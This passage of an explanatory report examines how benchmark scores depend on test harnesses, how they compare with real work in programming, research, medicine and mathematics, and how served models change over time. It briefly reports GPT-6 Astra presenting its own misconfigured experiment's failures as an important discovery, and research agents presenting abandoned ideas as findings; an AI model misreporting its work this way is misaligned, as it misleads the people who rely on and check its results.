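| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the reasoning budget from low to maximum added 45 points with the standard harness and less than one with the adapter. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model probably gains more from extra time to reconstruct it. The adapter scores were also near 100%, which left little room to improve. Runs with the maximum budget cost the least with both harnesses, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

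The standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which is hard to explain. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the table can't show how much of this is luck, and differences of a point or two between the adapter scores mean little. (ARC Prize's written policy also caps each run at $10,000, a limit that all 12 of these runs exceeded.)

The choice of harness can change the order of models as well as their scores.

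| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives all of these figures except Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't name the harness, but the figure is too high to be Fable's score on the standard harness. Fable leads by 11 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points on the adapter.

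Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. The same list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score near the top. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for relying on it.

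That headline goes too far. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and it preserves the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, although it was playing the public games, which are harder than the ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% therefore probably comes from the model.

### Tools and strategies in the harness

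ARC Prize does not let models run code by default. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema that lets them (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 95.35% with Schema. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases.

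When a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with a larger reasoning budget and kept the better result, which accounts for part of Schema's gain. A team can also design its harness around the public games, since anyone can study them. But these advantages probably don't account for most of the rise from 38% to 95%.

A harness can also contain so much human strategy that the score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness.

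The objection is weaker when the model builds its own tools. Another harness, PRO-LONG, let GPT-6 Astra run code, and the model wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

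### Splitting the variance of a leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the scores of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each feature of the measurement.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
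| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | about 27% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The benchmark's share of the variance is large because some benchmarks are harder than others. This raises or lowers all models' scores together, so it doesn't affect which model is better. The contributor, meaning whoever submitted the model, accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance, twice as much as the architecture (the design of the network). The contributor stands in for training data, tuning methods and other choices that the leaderboard doesn't record.

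"Deployment" here means the type of further training, such as training for chat, not a test condition. The table therefore compares different models and cannot show how much one model's score depends on the prompt or the harness. Researchers would need to run many models through several harnesses to estimate that.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that adjusts for contributor and type of training. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. Models at the top of a noisy ranking are usually there partly by luck, so some would drop in any second measurement. Some also moved because the ability estimate weights the benchmarks differently from a plain average.

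### Which score represents the capability

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions, which favours using the best obtainable score to measure it. That is also the relevant score for judging whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, since a determined attacker will look for a good harness. But no test can show that a better harness is impossible, so the best score so far may be below the model's limit. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, but OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled that score and Schema raised it sevenfold.

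Picking the best of several runs also raises the score by chance. If testers run the model from the earlier example ten times on the same 200 items, its average will be about 80%, but the best run will typically score above 82%.

Averaging scores makes sense across conditions that users neither choose nor care about, such as the order of the options or the random choice of words, but less sense across harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's 12 scores average 71.5%, but none of them is within eight points of that.

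Someone choosing a model for a job needs to know its score in the setting where they will use it. OpenAI recommends testing with retained reasoning and compaction because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use both. A developer whose software discards the reasoning may get results closer to the standard score. Fable 5.2 could then be the better choice for them, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher maximum score.

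In a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder, ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair way to compare companies. Human exams set the same time limit and calculator rules for everybody for the same reason. Fixed conditions are fair if they affect candidates about equally or are part of what the exam measures. Exam boards give large-print papers to candidates with poor sight because small print would test their eyesight.

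Human players of ARC-AGI-3 remember what they were thinking a move ago, while a model on the standard harness keeps only its notes. OpenAI regards this as an artificial handicap because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize considers deciding what to write down part of the test and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter score of 100% is the better measure of the ability to work out unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't reflect the model's difficulty managing with only its own notes, which lowers its score to 70.3% on the standard harness.

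## Benchmark scores compared with real work

Real work is far less controlled than any test harness. To find out whether a benchmark score predicts how well a model will do at work, researchers have to measure its work separately and compare the two. They have found large gaps in programming, medicine and research, and a much closer match in mathematics.

Benchmark scores can misstate how well models do real work, or rank the models in the wrong order. If a model solves 60% of the items in a programming benchmark but only 30% of similar jobs, its score overstates how well it does those jobs, though the benchmark may still show which of two models is better. If the model with the higher score does the job worse, the benchmark doesn't help in choosing between them either.

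A gap between benchmark scores and real-world results can have several causes, and not all of them are flaws in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 90% on a tax exam, but only half of the people who use it file a correct return. The exam may leave out part of the job, such as noticing that a client has forgotten to mention a second income. Its scoring program may check only the final figure and accept a return that an accountant would reject. Or the model may give good advice that people ignore or copy down wrongly. The first two problems count against the exam, because the model cannot do the work that its score suggests, but the third does not, because even a perfect adviser would get poor results with careless clients. The distinction can blur, because a good adviser also asks questions and makes sure the client has understood.

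### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

The maintainers of a real open-source project decide whether to merge code into its main version, even when the code passes tests like those of SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects what they would merge. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

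Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its repairs merged gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, about 56% of the models' repairs passed the tests, and the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests, even after this adjustment.

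The adjustment is less certain than the standard error indicates, because METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty from having only 47 human repairs. With so few, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the value most favourable to the models, a gap of about 18 points would remain.

Some rejected repairs did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. These differences in quality also affected how well the benchmark measured progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work because most of the additional repairs were of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, but its code was better, and the gain in usable code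 was larger than between the two earlier models.

Over the whole period, the benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that held the record at release. METR therefore regards the difference as weak evidence that scores exaggerate the speed of progress.

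The tests could also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audit for many of the hardest items. METR's maintainers looked at failed repairs for 27 issues and found a valid repair for only one issue. With a sample this small, the true rate could be almost 20%, so the result does not contradict the audit.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human programmers usually revise a fix after the maintainers comment on it, but each model had only one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to write. The study is good evidence that code can pass the tests without being ready to merge, but the size of that gap may be different for 2026 models.

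### Two models with the same index and different work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

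*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that their successors averaged 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task.

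The index therefore did not show an apparently large difference between two leading models. The estimate of that difference is imprecise, though, because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 17-point average lead would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 32 points. Fable 5.2 would probably still be the better choice for Epoch, but its lead could be small.

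An overall index can also hide differences between the benchmarks it combines. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index but 164 on a software version, on which Fable 5.1 scored 167.

In the October round, models made errors that most benchmarks don't test for. GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A benchmark with fixed questions rarely tests whether a model can tell a discovery from a mistake in its own experiment, because the benchmark's writers have already designed the experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer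 made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as two thirds of the way to automation. The model may have earned its points on the easy parts, and someone still has to find and correct its mistakes before anyone can use the work. Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of the original job a model can do.

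### Research without a fixed target

Benchmarks of AI research usually give an agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small language model. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. But most research has no such number, and a researcher must also choose what to test and recognise when an idea has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for using the model, an additional computing budget, and web access. The original authors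 then graded its paper from 1 (strong rejection) to 6 (strong acceptance).

The two papers scored 2 and 1. The agents did well at the part of research that engineering benchmarks cover. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. Scores on engineering tasks had predicted the agents' real engineering ability better than these experts had.

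Most of the failures were errors of judgement. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-made sets of examples, then presented the negative results as findings. They could send drafts to another AI agent for review, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Each spent less than half of the money available for using the model.

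A second experiment on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, produced nearly all of the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is a less likely explanation.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of them are also co-authors of the study. Blind reviewers would remove these biases, but their decisions are inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. As the original authors, the reviewers in this study had spent months on the questions, so they could see weaknesses that an ordinary reviewer might miss. Their verdicts were also clear-cut, and both papers exceeded the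 conference's page limit, which is an objective fault.

Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail at research, and newer models may do better. But the study does identify a skill that a benchmark with a fixed target doesn't test, deciding which experiments are worth doing. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence only that a model can carry out experiments.

### Good answers that did not reach the user

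In programming and research, people judged work that the models had produced alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested members of the public using a model. In late 2024, they gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios describing everyday medical problems and asked them which conditions were relevant and what care was needed, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

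The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
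| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

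The loss happened in two stages. First, users often left out facts the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and users supplied more in just seven of those. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, but only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they did little better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

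The table probably exaggerates the loss for conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The question about care allowed only one answer, and the models' average lead over their users on that question was much smaller, about 13 points.

Users clearly limited performance, but they were not solely to blame. Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, and doctors learn to ask. The models also sometimes misunderstood what users told them. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A user's failure to follow good advice does not weaken an exam score as evidence of medical knowledge. But a company cannot rely on that score alone to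 show that its chatbot can advise the public, because advising people also involves asking questions and explaining the answer, which the exam does not test.

Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether existing tests would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark, and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how their users did. On some topics a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. With only ten scenarios for each model, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores is clear.

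They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their success in a scenario did not predict how well people did in it. A benchmark with simulated users may therefore also miss the trouble real people have using the models. The three models tested are now old, and newer models may ask users better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that they do.

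### Why mathematics is a favourable case

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to Latent Space, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

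Models have become much better at mathematics outside the benchmark, which would not be expected if these scores reflected only preparation for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it credited the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

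Contamination cannot explain such a result, because no training data contained a proof that nobody had found. A lenient answer key could not have let a wrong solution through either. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of mathematical ability than any score, but it doesn't give a success rate, because it doesn't show how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve. The rise on FrontierMath and the proof both show great progress, but they don't establish a correlation that would let someone use a model's score to estimate how many theorems it can prove. Leading models now score close to 100%, so nobody can use the benchmark to predict which of them will prove the next conjecture either.

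Mathematics tests are unusually similar to real mathematical work. A conjecture contains everything needed to decide whether a proof is correct, while a prompt may leave out a software maintainer's standards or a patient's symptoms. A proof checker applies the same rules to exercises and discoveries, so experts have little reason to reject work that passes. Models can also make many attempts and keep one that passes, but no such program can pick the right answer from ten plausible answers to a medical question. Developers can use the same checks in training to give models a reliable signal of which attempts succeeded.

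Even in mathematics, FrontierMath tests only part of the work. Its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can decide which questions are worth asking, invent definitions, explain why a result is true, or make sure that the formal statement given to a computer expresses the intended conjecture. That last check is necessary because the computer would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

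Epoch has since built FrontierMath: Open Problems, and its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes this benchmark as a set of real unsolved research problems. The test is close to real work because a correct solution is itself a mathematical result. Few other fields could have such a benchmark. Programming comes fairly close, because tests can check what code does, but METR's maintainers also cared whether other people could read and maintain the code. The papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no comparable check.

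### Benchmarks built from paid work

Another way to narrow the gap is to take tasks from paid jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's result with a human one without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the human's in nearly half of the tasks.

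The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, produced very different results at about the same time. The projects include architecture, video, animation, web applications and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best agent at launch succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Scale AI reported that most of the successes were creative work with sound or images, such as making a logo, along with some writing and data work. The agents usually failed when a project required complex editing or had detailed instructions with many steps.

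Both tests use paid work and human judges, but GDPval's results could suggest that AI was close to professional level, while the freelance test's results could suggest that it could do almost none of the work. This is in large part because the tasks differ. GDPval's tasks are self-contained office work, mostly documents, slides and spreadsheets, with the instructions and necessary files supplied. The freelance projects involve more kinds of media and software.

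The freelance score has since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had a better harness, so the models account for only part of the increase. These are real gains in work that people would pay for, but agents still failed on more than four in five projects.

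Scoring programs can accept bad work. Human judges largely solve this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and replacing them with a language model brings the problem back. METR suspects that its warning about SWE-bench Verified also applies to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval judged by a language model.

The choice of occupations can change how models rank as well as how high they score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that a benchmark of leading models should not select fields by their share of GDP, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most valuable uses, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite doing badly at software engineering, whereas Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch's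 tasks. Each ranking may be right for the work it covers. Such differences would be expected if Raji and colleagues' criticism of "general" benchmarks is right, and Zhu found no clear sign that economic benchmarks share an ability that other benchmarks miss.

Tasks taken from real work also don't necessarily represent the whole job. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of real repairs, but Epoch AI describes them as mainly simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. The human repairs in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average. Programming also includes designing new features and deciding whether a request is a bad idea.

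Most work benchmarks also specify the task, while professionals often have to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is designed to test this skill with 50 simulated tax cases containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it did not warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The reply would get full marks if graded only on the question she asked, but a careful accountant would have mentioned the deadline. Surge AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the omission is easy to verify.

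Missing background is a problem even in very short tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of replying to an email about a possible job, which requires knowing the recipient's schedule and whether the job interests them. A benchmark that includes these facts in the prompt tests whether the model can write the reply, but in real use someone still has to collect them. A model with access to the recipient's calendar and messages might collect them itself, so the obstacle may be how the company has set up the model rather than how well the model writes.

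Jobs also include work that cannot be submitted as a file. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says the model is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer. A benchmark of finished documents leaves out negotiating with a client, training a colleague and taking responsibility when something goes wrong, so even a perfect score would not show that a company could do without the person who used to write the documents.

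Researchers can sample a wider range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are asking workers to evaluate AI on more than 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. Epoch AI recommends a simpler trial for individual employers, who can collect tasks their staff regularly do, give them to a model, and have the people who normally do the work judge the results. Such a trial uses the employer's own standards and includes details that a public benchmark would leave out. If staff will use the model rather than hand the work over to it, they should also do the tasks with and without its help, because in the Oxford trial a model's results alone were a poor guide to what people achieved with it.

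## Repeated tests of the same service and of successive versions

An employer who tests a model on its staff's tasks in March and then adopts it assumes the model will do them as well in June. That may be wrong, because the provider can adjust the model, change the software around it or replace it with a new version. Researchers have therefore put the same questions to one service at different times and to successive versions of a model. They often find changes in the models' behavior, but showing that their abilities have changed takes more work.

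### What can change without notice

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters, also called its weights, has a fixed file, and the model changes only if they change the file or the software that runs it. But most leading models are available only as a service. Customers send text to a named model on the company's computers through an API, an interface for other programs.

Some of these names, often containing a date, refer to a snapshot, which is a particular version that the company promises to keep. Others are aliases, which point to whichever version the company currently recommends. For example, the alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

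A snapshot does not keep everything constant either, because users reach the model's weights through a serving system. This system includes the hardware, the software that distributes requests among machines, and filters for harmful requests. Companies may also quantise a model, storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, which can alter its answers. Chatbots and coding tools add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before every conversation.

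| What the tester uses | What stays fixed | What can change unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the tester's own machine | The weights and the software | Nothing |
| A dated snapshot through an API | The weights, if the company keeps its promise | Hardware, serving software, precision, filters |
| An alias through an API | The name | The weights and everything above |
| A chatbot or coding tool | The product's name | All of this, plus the system prompt, tools and reasoning budget |

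Abraham and Bucknall read the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of the snapshots that their aliases currently point to. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot it is using. Eight publish release notes, which record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour.

None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the company's published evaluations. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the two. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so testers can later confirm that a version is identical to the one they tested.

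One person scored the documents, though a co-author checked the evidence. The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they make undisclosed changes.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study seemed to confirm this. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of the model. One task was to say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime, with an instruction to think step by step. In the first version of the study, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

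All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes, and that only the default answer had changed.

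Chen and colleagues later added 500 randomly chosen composites of their own. On this fairer test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, the figures people usually quote. The study also reports the accuracy for each kind of number.

| Numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version still gave nearly the same answer to every question, which scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March version did better because it recognised 70% of the composites, though this may have taken very little mathematics. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so someone who looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84% on such a test.

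This shortcut would explain how the March version could do fairly well on random composites and badly on those in the reply, though that does not prove GPT-4 used it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not show that a number was composite. They also looked at the model's written reasoning. In one answer, the March version listed all the primes it needed to try and then wrote that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

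Chance does not plausibly explain a fall of 33 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a "null test", which measures an unchanged model twice to see how large a difference noise alone produces. It points out that Chen and colleagues did something similar. When they asked the same version again, 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers changed.

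Much of the change was in whether GPT-4 followed the instruction to think step by step. In March, adding this instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it made no difference because the model did not follow it. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

### Why behaviour and ability need separate tests

Narayanan and Kapoor separate a model's "capability" from its "behaviour" in response to a particular prompt, much as Millière and Rathkopf separate competence from performance. In 2023, a model acquired its capabilities mostly in its initial training, which costs too much to repeat. Companies then adjusted its behaviour with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper further training that they could repeat often. A sudden change in a model's answers was therefore more likely to be a change in behaviour than in capability. That inference is weaker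 for the reasoning models of 2026, because developers now also use later training to build problem-solving skill.

Other results from Chen and colleagues show that a model's scores can change greatly without a similar change in its abilities. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 23.4% in June, which does not suggest that it had lost the ability to choose an option. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started to add non-code text around the code, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that this extra text counted against it. On 340 questions from a medical licensing exam, where the prompt asked for a familiar kind of answer, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.1%, which could be chance.

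To show that a model has lost an ability, a tester would have to look for prompts that suit the new version and find that it still fails. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later wrote that in the GPT-4 episode, users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. But even if the capability remains, the old score is not necessarily a reliable description of the service. Software that runs GPT-4's code automatically stops working when the model adds a line of explanation, however good the code is. The reply in AI as Normal Technology accepts this and adds that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, so developers could not avoid such changes for long.

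### Monitoring services from outside

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different. Detecting an unlabelled change requires repeated testing, and running a benchmark every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The researchers send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, the unit of text that it predicts at each step. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and almost any change to the model shifts these numbers slightly.

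The numbers also vary when nothing has changed, partly because the service processes each request together with other customers' requests. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average many requests and compare two periods with the statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for running 100 algebra questions from MMLU every hour.

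The team followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They counted a change only if S rose above 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They probably missed many smaller changes because the rule was so strict.

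The rate of change varied by provider. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. One of OpenAI's endpoints was a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 that stayed stable from June to December 2025, so a company can keep a dated version steady. GPT-4o did change on Microsoft's Azure service during the same months. Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers.

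Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The service can change even if the weights file does not when another company runs the model, which users might not expect. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

The signal cannot show whether a model got better or worse. A new value of S could come from new weights, another graphics card or a different system prompt. In one case, the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts numbers into text. The signal can also miss changes, because a change that makes a model stop writing sooner may not affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues propose the method as an alarm that tells people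 when to run fuller tests. It works only where the service returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

### Faults around an unchanged model

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and the company traced the complaints to three faults in its serving system. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for several days. For almost two weeks, a compiler fault disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked out the most probable next tokens.

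In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand. In a later technical account, quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that its own evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also runs the same model on three kinds of hardware, so a fault on one affects only some users.

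A benchmark could miss such a fault. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of items but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 16% of requests, the average falls to 78.4%. A test with 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so one run could not distinguish this 1.6-point fall from chance. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see a drop of about 10 points on similar tasks.

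Similar complaints in the spring of 2026 had causes even further from the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster, but users found it less intelligent |
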